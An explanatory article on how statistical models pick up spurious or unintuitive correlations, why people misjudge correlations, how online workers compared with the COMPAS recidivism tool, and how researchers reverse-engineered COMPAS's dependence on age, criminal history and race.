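# Unintuitive correlations learned by statistical models, and why people fail to spot them

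## How a model comes to depend on a pattern nobody expected

A statistical model is a formula that uses patterns in the records of past cases to make a prediction about a new one. Banks use such models to predict who will repay a loan, hospitals to read X-rays, and courts and probation services to judge who is likely to commit another crime. Any expert would have suggested many of the patterns, such as the link between a long criminal record and a new arrest, but others are strange. A model may depend on the make of a scanner, a postcode, or a regularity in an image that people can't see, and those who read its predictions every day may never find out. This follows from the ordinary way of building a model. Predicting reoffending, or recidivism, is a good example because most of the inputs are familiar, such as age and past arrests.

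A recidivism model produces a risk score, which is a number or category, such as "7 out of 10" or "high", that indicates how likely a person is to reoffend. American courts consult such scores at sentencing, including those from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings are secret. Deeks (2019) points out that the main user of the prediction there is the judge. To decide whether to trust the score, a judge needs to know roughly where it came from.

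### Features, labels and weights

Suppose a developer has a file on 1,000 people who left prison more than two years ago. Each row describes one person. Most columns hold features, the inputs to the model, such as age, number of prior arrests and answers to a questionnaire. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome the model has to predict. The label is 1 if the police arrested the person again within two years and 0 if they did not. It is 1 for 400 of the 1,000 people.

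A simple model gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. It might look like this:

risk = 0.55 + 0.04 × (prior arrests) − 0.008 × (age)

The model gives a 25-year-old with three prior arrests a score of 0.47, meaning a 47% chance of rearrest, and a 50-year-old with none a score of 0.15. If the police did arrest the 25-year-old again, the label is 1 and the squared difference between the label and the prediction is (1 − 0.47)², or 0.28; if they did not, the label is 0 and the squared difference is 0.47², or 0.22. To fit, or train, the model, a computer searches for the weights that give the lowest average of these squared differences across everyone in the file, so the developer does not pick them by hand. Other models use different formulas and measures of error, and a large neural network has billions of weights, but they are fitted in much the same way.

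Nothing in that average depends on what a column means. If shoe size lowers the error, shoe size gets a weight.

The label, rearrest, is a proxy for reoffending, meaning a measured quantity that stands in for it. The police miss some people who reoffend and arrest some who did nothing, so a model that predicts rearrest well is partly predicting what the police do. Features can be proxies too. Where people of different ethnic groups live in different places, a postcode still carries information about ethnicity after the ethnicity column is deleted.

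A low error on the training file proves little, since the computer set the weights to fit that file. Developers therefore set some people aside before fitting, usually at random, and measure the model's accuracy on their data. This standard check works very well against one kind of misleading pattern but hardly at all against some others.

### Five hundred coin tosses

If someone tossed a coin 500 times for each of the 1,000 people and added the results to the file as 500 new columns, those columns would be pure noise, unrelated to rearrest. By convention, a correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that strong no more than 5% of the time. About 25 of the 500 coin columns, or 5%, would therefore pass the test.

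Chance correlations can look rather convincing. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship, and between two unrelated columns it scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, where n is the number of people. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) uses this distribution as a yardstick for correlations in real data. For 1,000 people the standard deviation is 0.032, so the threshold for significance is about 0.06. The strongest of 500 such correlations is typically a little over three standard deviations from zero, at roughly 0.1. If one column records coin flips and the other rearrests, a correlation of that size means that about 45% of the people who got heads were rearrested and 35% of those who got tails, or the reverse, a gap that would be taken for a real finding in many offices.

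The strongest chance correlation rises slowly as columns are added, reaching about 0.12 with 5,000 columns. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (Fan, Han and Liu, 2013) counts this among the basic problems of datasets with very many measurements per person. Adding people reduces the problem. With 10,000 rows, the strongest correlation for any of the 500 coins drops to about 0.03.

A model that uses all the coins together is more misleading than any single column. With half as many columns as people, an ordinary regression will account for about half of the variation in the label, even though the coins are unrelated to it. Statisticians call a version of this Freedman's paradox, after David Freedman. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (2010) recounts his 1983 simulation, which used 100 rows and 51 columns of random numbers.

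The developer can detect these chance correlations by testing on held-out data, such as 1,000 new people with new coin tosses. Each of the 25 columns that passed the first time again has a 5% chance of passing, so one or two probably will, and any that do are as likely as not to correlate in the opposite direction. On the new people, the regression on all 500 columns has about twice the squared error the developer would get by predicting 40% for everyone.

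### What a random split cannot catch

Unlike coin tosses, facts about people are correlated with other facts about them. Suppose the file records each person's email provider, and one provider is popular with young people. Suppose also that 50% of people under 30 have a rearrest on record, compared with 30% of older people.

| Group | People | Rearrests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, popular provider | 400 | 200 | 50% |
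| Under 30, other provider | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 30 or over, popular provider | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 30 or over, other provider | 400 | 120 | 30% |

Within each age group, the rearrest rate is the same for every email provider. Across the whole file, though, 46% of the popular provider's users were rearrested, compared with 34% of everyone else. Age affects both which provider people use and whether they are rearrested, so a model without an age column will put weight on the provider.

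Such associations are common in records about people. *Clustered Environments and Randomized Genes* (Davey Smith, Lawlor and colleagues, 2007) examined 96 traits of 4,286 British women aged 60 to 79, covering behaviour, social position and physiology. Chance alone would make 228 of the 4,560 pairs of traits significant at the 5% level, but 2,447 were. The study also paired the traits with 23 genetic variants, which are inherited more or less independently of how a woman lives. Chance would make 110 of those pairs significant, and 120 were. Some of the 2,447 correlations between traits surely reflect cause and effect, though the count does not show how many. But the typical significant correlation between traits was only 0.08, weaker than that of the best coin in the invented file, so the size of a correlation is a poor guide to whether chance produced it.

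Data collection can also create a pattern. Suppose the 1,000 records come in equal numbers from two probation offices, North and South, whose clients reoffend equally often. North uses a revised intake form and looks up rearrests in a national database. South uses the old form and checks only county records, so it misses arrests elsewhere. The label is therefore 1 for 250 of North's 500 people and for 150 of South's. The form's version number correlates with the rearrest label at 0.2, twice as strongly as the luckiest coin, only because it shows which office checked the records.

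A developer who splits this file at random will not notice the problem. Both parts contain people from both offices, and in both parts the rearrest rate is about 50% for the revised form and about 30% for the old one. A model that uses the form number will therefore predict better on the held-out people than one that ignores it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) derives a similar trade-off mathematically, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on new data from the same source. The predictions become wrong when a third office adopts the revised form but still checks county records. If the model attributes the whole difference in rearrest rates to the form number, it will add 20 percentage points to the predicted risk of everyone in that office. Models that read X-rays have used the marks of particular hospitals in much the same way.

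### Shortcuts

Psychologists who study animals call this problem unintended cue learning, and machine learning researchers have called it dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped these ideas under the word "shortcut". They describe laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences in colour, although rats see colour badly. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer find their way once the experimenters controlled for odour.

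The researchers also trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the shapes were and nothing useful about what they looked like.

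At least three rules would have solved the original task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or check the position. All three can do well on held-out pictures from the same source, so testing on such pictures cannot show which rule the network follows. Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the data they work on. Some work only on the training data and fail on held-out data, as with the coins. Others, called shortcuts, also work on held-out data from the same source but fail when the data change systematically. The intended rule keeps working after the change. Their main practical advice is therefore to test models on data that deliberately differ from the training data, such as pictures with objects in other positions or records from other hospitals or probation offices.

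That advice is incomplete because no rule survives every conceivable change, so someone has to decide which changes matter. A developer who never thought about intake forms will not think to test the model across different ones. People also tend to assume that a machine that performs like a human works like one, which Geirhos and colleagues call the "same strategy assumption". Under this assumption, the owner of an accurate model has little reason to look for unexpected patterns.

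A spurious correlation becomes a shortcut when a trained model uses it in place of the intended evidence. *UNMASK* (2026) treats the presence of a correlation in the data and the model's use of it as separate things to establish, since a model may rely on only some of the spurious correlations available to it. The form number in the probation file is a spurious correlation whether or not anyone fits a model. It is a shortcut only if the model's scores depend on it, and accuracy figures can't establish that. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes current practice on the same grounds, because two models can behave identically on a test while one uses sound reasoning and the other uses a brittle rule of thumb.

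### Strange patterns that hold up

Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it is not causal, either because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both of the others. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word differently. Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed 287 papers in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, which appeared in the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2026, and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. The most common objection to a pattern was that it fails to carry over to new data (126 papers), followed by objections that it was irrelevant to the task (104), that it did harm (80) and that no human would use it (53). Some papers contained more than one of these objections.

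In practice, a correlation can be spurious under one definition and not under another. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The range of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither affects the other, so a statistician calls the correlation between them spurious. Yet a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night would keep doing fairly well. The email provider in the probation file has the same structure. It is a less reliable predictor only because young people's preferences for email providers are more likely to change than the moon's cycle.

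For judging predictions, it is useful to define a spurious correlation as an association that helps prediction in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the outcome, so it may fail elsewhere. This differs slightly from the statistician's definition. People can disagree about what counts as "meaningful", but the definition doesn't depend on whether the pattern surprises anyone.

A pattern can be unintuitive, in the sense that people do not expect it, in three ways:

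- People cannot perceive it. Photographs contain fine-grained patterns, almost invisible to the eye, that image models use to tell objects apart.
- People can perceive it but would not think of it. In one study of employees, those who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs.
- People expect the opposite. In some probation file, the people with the longest criminal records might have the fewest rearrests, because parole officers send them back to prison for small breaches of the rules and the police have no chance to arrest them.

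Selbst and Barocas (2018) discuss the browser case in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* and use more precise terms. They call results "unintuitive" if they make sense once explained, "counterintuitive" if they are the opposite of what people expect, and "nonintuitive" if they involve relationships about which people have no intuition. They treat inscrutability, where a formula is too complicated to follow, as a separate problem. The distinction matters for risk scores because a one-page table of six items and their points is easy to follow but can still contain an item that nobody can explain.

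The three examples are odd, but that alone doesn't make them spurious. The parole pattern would be real, and it would predict the label well for as long as parole officers kept to their habits. It would mislead only a judge who took the label for crime. The company's chief analytics officer explained the browser pattern by saying that someone who bothers to replace the default browser is an informed consumer who makes active choices. That may be true, but such explanations are easy to invent. Selbst and Barocas mention a well-known image model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation would have sounded just as good with either animal in the snow, and they admit that they disagreed about which it was while writing about the model.

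Testing the pattern in new circumstances gives better evidence. If the browser pattern disappears among new employees of the same firm, it was probably chance, like the coins. If it holds there but disappears at another firm, the first firm's hiring or record-keeping may have produced it. If it holds at many firms over many years, it is useful for prediction even if nobody ever explains it, though it may stop being useful if firms start installing the browser themselves.

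## Which correlations people notice and which they miss

People are rather bad at noticing correlations. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, often by showing people data in which the researchers had set the correlations. Participants tended to report the patterns they expected, including some that were absent, and to miss others that were present.

### Signs that seem to fit

The best-known experiments are by the American psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman. They began with the Draw-a-Person test, in which a psychologist asks people to draw human figures and infers their personalities from "signs" in the drawings. Many studies had already found that these signs did not reliably indicate personality, but clinicians still believed in them (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, *Illusory Correlation*, 2015). In the Chapmans' 1967 study, 91% of clinicians said that unusual eyes indicated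 suspiciousness, and 82% said that a large head indicated intelligence.

To test whether the clinicians had learned these associations from their patients, the Chapmans showed undergraduates a set of drawings, each with two statements about the man who drew it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. They assigned the statements at random, so the statements were unrelated to the drawings. The students still reported that unusual eyes went with suspiciousness and broad shoulders with manliness, just as the clinicians had. The associations evidently came from the ideas themselves rather than from experience with patients, since suspicion makes people think of eyes.

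The Chapmans called this an illusory correlation, a term for cases where people report a correlation between things that are unrelated, less closely related than they think, or related in the opposite direction.

In 1969 they repeated the study with the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. The diagnosis was homosexuality, which American psychiatrists classed as a mental disorder until 1973. Most clinicians named signs such as seeing feminine clothing or genitals in the blots. Students who saw responses randomly paired with descriptions named the same signs. Both groups mostly missed a few other signs that had some support from earlier research but no obvious connection with the diagnosis. The paper's title calls illusory correlation "an obstacle to the use of valid psychodiagnostic signs".

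"Valid" here means only that a sign correlated with the recorded diagnosis, which is enough for a statistical model to use it. A model fitted to the same records would have given weight to the signs that the clinicians overlooked and little or none to those they liked, because what a response brings to mind doesn't affect the model's error.

Training doesn't necessarily stop people from seeing correlations that aren't there. Watts and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by Dowling and Graham on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire that clinicians score on ten scales. Students studied pairings of the scales with statements about behaviour, such as "often complains about his health". No statement was paired with one scale more often than another, but undergraduates reported a link for six of the ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the test reported one for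 nine. *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) reports illusory correlations in handwriting analysis, using samples paired at random with made-up personality profiles.

Part of the explanation is which cases people remember. Suppose a probation officer believes that clients who miss their first appointment are more likely to be rearrested, and that the 1,000 people in the invented probation file look like this:

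| | Rearrested | Not rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Missed first appointment | 80 | 120 |
| Kept first appointment | 320 | 480 |

The rearrest rate is 40% in both rows, so missing the appointment doesn't help predict rearrest. But the officer can think of 80 people who missed it and were rearrested, and each seems to confirm the theory. The 480 who attended and were not rearrested are much less memorable. Judging a correlation takes all four numbers. A computer fitting a model counts every case equally, but people rely mostly on the top-left number, according to Watts and colleagues. They give the same explanation for the belief that a full moon brings violent crime and other odd behaviour. In one survey 49.4% of college students held this belief, though a review of 37 studies found no such effect.

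### Correlations too weak to see

How strong does a correlation have to be before people see it without a theory to guide them? Jennings, Amabile and Ross (1982), in *Informal covariation assessment*, compared judgments based on data with judgments based on theory. In the data condition, people briefly studied ten pairs of numbers, said whether the relationship was positive or negative, and rated its strength from 0 to 100. Well, Boyce and colleagues (1988), in *Prediction and judgment as indicators of sensitivity to covariation of continuous variables*, report that the average ratings roughly followed a formula, where r is the true correlation:

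rating = 100 × (1 − √(1 − r²))

People rated a correlation of 0.4 at no more than 10 to 15, and their average rating did not reach the middle of the scale until the correlation was about 0.85. The intake form in the probation file had a correlation of 0.2 with rearrest, which any model would use, but the formula gives that correlation a rating of only 2.

The low ratings may be reasonable. Statisticians often square the correlation to get the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, and 0.4 squared is 16%, not far from what people said. The spread of the answers is harder to justify, because at least a quarter of the judgments had the wrong sign when the true correlation was 0.6.

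People estimated much higher correlations when they had a theory. Asked about pairs of familiar traits without seeing any data, they often guessed correlations well above those that researchers had measured. Expectations also affected how people read data in a 1984 study by Wright and Murphy, cited by Well and colleagues. People saw a stronger relationship in the numbers when the accompanying story led them to expect one. Someone reading risk scores is therefore likely to overrate features that sound relevant and overlook a moderate correlation with one that does not.

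### Online workers against COMPAS

These experiments mostly test one correlation at a time. Predicting whether someone will reoffend requires combining several, and people at first seemed to do this surprisingly well. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared the COMPAS tool's predictions with those of 400 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

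The researchers picked 1,000 defendants at random from records in Broward County, Florida. Each worker read short descriptions of 50 of them, giving age, sex, current charge and past offences, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. After every answer, the worker found out whether it matched the record. Twenty workers judged each defendant, and their majority vote was correct 67.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. A second group of workers, who also learned the defendant's race, scored 66.5%. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) note in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* that the differences were not statistically significant.

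However, the accuracy of a majority vote among 20 workers doesn't show how well one person, such as a judge, would predict. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak 2019) examined the individual answers and found that accuracy ranged from 38% for the worst workers to 80% for the best, with an average of 62%. Bansak also treated the share of workers who predicted a new crime as a probability, so that 18 votes out of 20 meant 90%. By that measure the crowd was overconfident, and an ordinary regression gave much more reliable probabilities. This test is a little unfair to the workers, since nobody had asked them for a probability.

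The workers also had an advantage over the students in the Chapmans' experiments, because the descriptions they read contained little except features that predict rearrest. Dressel and Farid found that a simple formula with just two features, age and number of prior convictions, was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 137. The workers were told both facts, and most people would guess that young defendants with long records are more likely to reoffend, so the workers didn't need to find an unintuitive pattern.

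In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 645 workers, then made it harder by giving some workers no feedback, adding predictions of violent crime, and asking everyone for a probability. The table gives the accuracy of individual workers, rather than majority votes, on the same 1,000 defendants.

| Prediction | Feedback | Workers | COMPAS | Always predicting "no" |
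|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest (Dressel and Farid) | Yes | 62% | 65% | 52% |
| Any rearrest (Lin and colleagues) | Yes | 64% | 65% | 52% |
| Any rearrest (Lin and colleagues) | No | 62% | 65% | 52% |
| Violent rearrest (Lin and colleagues) | Yes | 83% | 89% | 89% |
| Violent rearrest (Lin and colleagues) | No | 60% | 89% | 89% |

The original result held up, but the workers did much worse on violent crime. Only 11% of the defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. Lin and colleagues told the workers this repeatedly, but those without feedback still predicted far too many such arrests. COMPAS was 89% accurate, but predicting "no" for everybody does just as well. The gap between the workers' 60% and COMPAS's 89% therefore shows that people overestimated the risk, not that COMPAS could pick out the violent defendants.

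A fairer test is whether people can rank defendants by risk. Lin and colleagues tested this with records from another risk tool, the LSI-R, which contain ten further features, such as drinking, employment and friends. In one set of 1,954 people on probation, 9% went back to prison. Workers who read the fuller descriptions ranked these people without feedback, and the half they ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who went back. A random half would have contained about 50%. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by the LSI-R and 80% when ranked by a regression that Lin and colleagues fitted themselves. In a smaller set of 311 people the gap was narrower, at 57% for the workers, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the regression.

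With only the basic facts, the workers ranked people about as well as the formulas did. The ten extra features improved the regression's ranking but made little difference to the workers'. This is probably the study's most useful result for understanding what people miss, because the descriptions stated every feature in plain English and all were relevant, yet people could not use them to predict better.

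Lawyers still disagree about what these experiments mean for courts. In *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, Slobogin (2026) concludes from them that judges are likely to do much worse on their own than with valid expert testimony. That may well be right, but Slobogin partly blames the "noise" in the fuller descriptions, and Lin and colleagues found that the extra detail did not make the workers perform worse. Real court files also contain irrelevant and distracting material that might make judgments worse, but the experiment did not test that. It did not test judges either, although Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which statistical tools outperformed judges and correctional officers.

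### Why courts give so little feedback

Dressel and Farid rejected the criticism that feedback had made their experiment unrealistic. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Farid argued that judges, parole boards and probation officers build up a lot of information about people over the years, which online workers don't have. This is a reasonable point, but experience teaches people to predict only if they find out how their predictions turned out.

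Judges seldom find out quickly whether their predictions were right. The outcome may not be known for two years, by which time another court may be handling the person's case, and Lin and colleagues note that the judge may never hear of it. The outcomes that judges do learn are also a skewed sample. If a judge jails the 30 most dangerous-looking defendants out of 100, nobody learns what those 30 would have done if released. Tan and colleagues mention this difficulty, known as the "selective labels" problem. A judge who wrongly believes that a whole type of defendant is dangerous, and always jails them, will never see evidence of the mistake.

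Lin and colleagues suggest that judges record their risk estimates and later receive the actual rearrest rates for the people they had considered dangerous. This would probably correct a general tendency to overestimate risk, as feedback did for the online workers. Lin and colleagues are less hopeful that it would help judges tell which defendants are riskier than others. If a 25-year-old with three prior arrests, a drinking problem and no job is arrested again, the judge cannot tell from that one outcome which of these facts mattered, if any.

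### Predicting well without knowing why

No one in these experiments looked at COMPAS's scores and tried to work out what had produced them. Even in a very simple task, people can match a formula's accuracy without being able to work out what produced its results.

Well and colleagues showed 40 undergraduates figures on commuting distance and work efficiency for employees at three imaginary companies. Each company had 60 employees, and the correlations were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Half the students also predicted the efficiency of 30 employees at each company from their commutes. For each extra unit of distance, the efficiency they predicted rose on average by 0.07, 0.65 and 0.81 points, close to the 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 of the best possible predictions. All 20 students predicted more accurately as the correlation got stronger.

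Then they rated the strength of each relationship from 0 to 100. The same students gave average ratings of 29, 42 and 61. Of the 40 students, 15 rated a weaker correlation as equal to or stronger than a stronger one at least once. Making the predictions first had no clear effect on the ratings. The wording of the question may explain some of the difficulty, since "strength" could mean how steeply efficiency rises or how closely the employees follow the trend, and few people are used to putting a number on either. Still, students who had just used a relationship competently could not describe it well, even with only one feature to think about.

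Two predictors can be equally accurate and still rely on different things. Tan and colleagues turned the votes of Dressel and Farid's workers into a score from 1 to 10 and compared it with COMPAS's. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.52, whereas the correlation between the scores from the two groups of workers, one told the defendants' race and one not, was 0.93. The workers and COMPAS disagreed about 32% of the defendants, and each was right about roughly half of those.

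To see where the difference came from, Tan and colleagues fitted readable models, made up of simple curves, to both sets of scores. Age and number of prior offences were the most important features in both. The workers gave more weight than COMPAS did to prior offences and to whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour.

The same method found a possible effect of race. Telling workers a defendant's race had hardly changed their accuracy, but it seems to have lowered the scores of white defendants and raised those of others, by about 0.15 points on the ten-point scale. Different workers took part in the two conditions, so the shift may only reflect who was in each group. If the effect is real, it is far too small to spot by reading the predictions, and the workers themselves may not have known about it.

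## COMPAS: working out a recidivism formula from its scores

COMPAS's formula is secret, so Tan and colleagues fitted curves to its scores. Other researchers and one news organisation have also tried to work out the formula, using scores and public records from a single Florida county. They agree that age matters a great deal, probably more than most people reading a score would guess. They disagree about race and criminal history, partly because of a problem that more data of the same kind would not solve.

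### What the company has published

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe, now called Equivant, first developed it in 1998, and American courts and prison authorities use it in decisions about bail, sentencing, parole and treatment. Its questionnaire has 137 items, some taken from criminal records and others from the defendant's answers. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives two of the items as examples: whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail or prison, and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs.

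The software computes one score for recidivism in general and another for violent recidivism. It first combines related items into subscales, such as "history of violence", and then combines the subscales with the defendant's current age and age at first arrest. The violence formula appears in Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, quote. In tidier notation it is:

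violence score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The weights, w₁ to w₅, and the way the items make up each subscale are secret. Only the two ages can lower the score. The software converts this raw score to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

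The whole COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items. People often cite this as the number of features COMPAS uses to predict recidivism, but the scores use fewer. The three subscales in the violence formula contain 26 items in total. The general score uses the subscales for criminal involvement, substance abuse, and vocation and education, which also contain 26 items in total.

A defendant sees almost none of this. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument of a defendant named Loomis that using a secret formula to help sentence him violated his right to due process, though it told lower courts not to let the score determine a sentence. Rudin and colleagues also describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who found a mistake on his COMPAS form after a parole board had turned him down. He couldn't show that the mistake had changed his score because he didn't know how the score was calculated.

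### Three age bands and an effect of race

The public data come from Broward County, where judges use COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to court and jail records. Its best-known finding is that COMPAS's errors differed by race. Among people with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

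The journalists also tried to find out what drove the scores. They fitted a regression that predicted whether a defendant's score was above "low" from age, race, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant later reoffended. Among the 6,172 defendants in the general score analysis, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score when the other factors were equal. Among the 4,020 in the violence score analysis, they were 77% more likely. Age had an even stronger effect. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher general score, and 6.4 times as likely to get a higher violence score.

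The regression's weak point is that it sorted people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. It therefore treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. If COMPAS gives the younger one a higher score, the regression can attribute the difference only to other variables, such as race. Black defendants in the county were younger, with a median age of 27 at assessment, compared with 33 for white defendants.

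Suppose a formula subtracts 0.05 points for each year of age and doesn't use race at all. If the Black defendants in the middle band are 32 on average and the white ones are 35, the Black defendants will score 0.15 points higher on average. In a regression with one term for the whole band, this difference will appear as an effect of race.

### How much of the violence score is age

Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, used the same data to study a legal question. American courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency because young people are less able to control themselves, but being young raises a defendant's risk score. A judge who sees only the words "high risk" may take them as a sign of bad character and give a longer sentence to someone whose main risk factor is being 19.

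Stevenson and Slobogin measured how much of the variation in the raw violence score various factors accounted for. Their regression used a separate term for each year of age, which avoids the problem with ProPublica's age bands.

| Factors in the regression | Share of variation in the violence score |
|---|---|
| Age | 57% |
| Criminal history and current charge | about 20% |
| Sex and race | 10% |
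| Age and number of prior arrests | 68% |
| All seven factors | 72% |

Age still accounted for another 48% of the variation when added last, after all the other factors. No other factor added more than 5%. Age mattered less to the general score, where it accounted for 27% of the variation alone and 23% when added last.

They also report that 18-year-olds have violence scores twice as high, on average, as 40-year-olds. The raw scores are negative and Stevenson and Slobogin added five to each, so a different constant would have given a different ratio. This makes the ratio less meaningful than the percentages in the table, which do not depend on the constant.

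Most people would guess that younger defendants get higher risk scores, but fewer would guess that a score for violence is much more closely correlated with age than with past arrests. The size of the correlation is unintuitive, but it has a real basis, since younger adults in Broward County did reoffend more often. Other risk tools also give age a lot of weight. Stevenson and Slobogin looked at eight with published formulas, and in each of them the gap between an 18-year-old and a 50-year-old was worth at least as many points as the measure of criminal history they compared it with.

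They acknowledge that some of age's apparent effect may come from questionnaire items that vary with age, such as employment, and are missing from their data. But they argue that this makes little practical difference, because young people get much higher scores either way. That is a good answer for a judge who wants to avoid punishing youth, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what is in the formula.

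### The trouble with missing items

Suppose a simple score has the formula

score = −0.05 × age + job points

where job points are zero for someone with steady work and higher for someone without it. A researcher has everyone's age and score but not their job points. Older people tend to have steadier work, so average job points fall by 0.03 for each year of age.

| Age | Age term | Average job points | Average score | Lowest score |
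|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 30 | −1.5 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| 40 | −2.0 | 0.6 | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| 50 | −2.5 | 0.3 | −2.2 | −2.5 |

The average score falls by 0.8 for every ten years of age, so a regression on age gives a weight of −0.08 per year. The true weight is −0.05, and the other −0.03 comes from the job points. Adding a million more records would not change the result. The −0.08 correctly predicts how much lower an older person's score will be on average, but it is not the weight that the formula gives to age.

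The same confusion can arise with race. If Black and white defendants differ in their average job points, a regression that omits job points will show an effect of race, even though the formula doesn't include race.

The last column suggests a way around the problem. Job points can't be negative, so the lowest score at each age belongs to someone with none and equals the age term alone. The lowest scores fall by 0.5 every ten years, which gives the correct weight of −0.05.

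This works only if at least one person of each age has zero job points. Suppose everyone aged 20 has at least 0.2 points, perhaps because nobody that young has held a job for long. The lowest score at 20 is then −0.8 instead of −1.0. The lowest scores fall by 0.07 a year between 20 and 30 and by 0.05 a year after that, so the researcher sees a bend that isn't in the formula.

### Reading the age term off the lowest scores

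Rudin and colleagues used this method on COMPAS. The method suits the documented formula because everything except the two ages can only add points. At any given age, the lowest score should belong to someone whose current arrest is their first and who has no points on any subscale.

They confirmed that, for most ages, Broward County had people with no criminal history who were first arrested at their current age. They could not check the subscales for work, education and drugs, because the public data don't include those answers. They thought it likely that some people scored zero on those subscales too, since each item has only a few possible answers and the least risky one is often common.

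Plotted against age, the lowest scores formed a curve, steep for young people and flatter for older ones. They would have formed a straight line if the documentation were right. Rudin and colleagues approximated the curve with straight line segments.

| Score | Age range | Change in raw score per year |
|---|---|---|
| General | up to 33 | −0.056 |
| General | 33 to 50 | −0.033 |
| General | over 50 | −0.021 |
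| Violence | up to 22 | −0.205 |
| Violence | 22 to 35 | −0.070 |
| Violence | 35 to 48 | −0.040 |
| Violence | over 48 | −0.026 |

They fitted these pieces to about 100 people for each score, after removing fewer than ten whose recorded ages seemed wrong. That is a small number, but scores from a computer program contain no random noise, and the lower edge of the plot was smooth. The very steep slope below 22 is the least certain part, because people that young may rarely have zero points for work and education, which would produce a false bend like the one in the example. That would not as easily explain why the curve keeps flattening through people's thirties and forties.

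ProPublica's regression put everyone between 26 and 44 in one age band, which could hide a large effect of age. On the curve, the age term of the violence score falls by 0.98 points between those ages, more than the standard deviation of the whole score (0.86 in Stevenson and Slobogin's data).

Age also accounts for part of the racial difference in COMPAS's errors. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and for nobody else. Among people with no new arrest, the rule wrongly flagged Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants, although it didn't use race. The gap for COMPAS was about 22 points.

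Rudin and colleagues also criticise earlier attempts to explain the scores. They fault Stevenson and Slobogin for using linear models. For age, this criticism is unfair, because a linear model with a separate term for each year of age can follow any curve. The group's objection about missing items is much stronger, and it also applies to Tan and colleagues' curves.

### Criminal history and race after removing age

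Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each person's score and looked for patterns in the remainder. They expected criminal history to explain much of it, but even flexible machine-learning models that used the criminal records predicted it badly. They concluded that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history. If so, this is more surprising than the result about age, since most people would expect a recidivism score to depend mainly on past crimes.

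They also list people with long records and very low scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, and received a violence score of 1. Rudin and colleagues suspect data entry errors, because only the two ages can lower a score, and the age curve is nearly flat for older people. But they also estimate that the age term falls by about half a point between ages 48 and 68, so a heavy weight on age may explain some of these cases without any error.

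They compared models of the remainder with and without a race column. With race included, the typical error of their best model fell from 0.521 to 0.506 for the general score, and from 0.452 to 0.443 for the violence score. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

Even these small drops in error could reflect a noticeable difference between groups. The linear model's error for the general score fell from 0.573 to 0.562, a drop in squared error of 0.0125. If two groups are the same size and their averages differ by d, knowing the group reduces the squared error by d²/4. This gives a gap of about 0.22 points, the same as four years of age for someone in their twenties, though the calculation is rough and ignores any overlap between race and the other features. Missing answers about work or drugs could produce such a gap,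 so it wouldn't show that the formula uses race.

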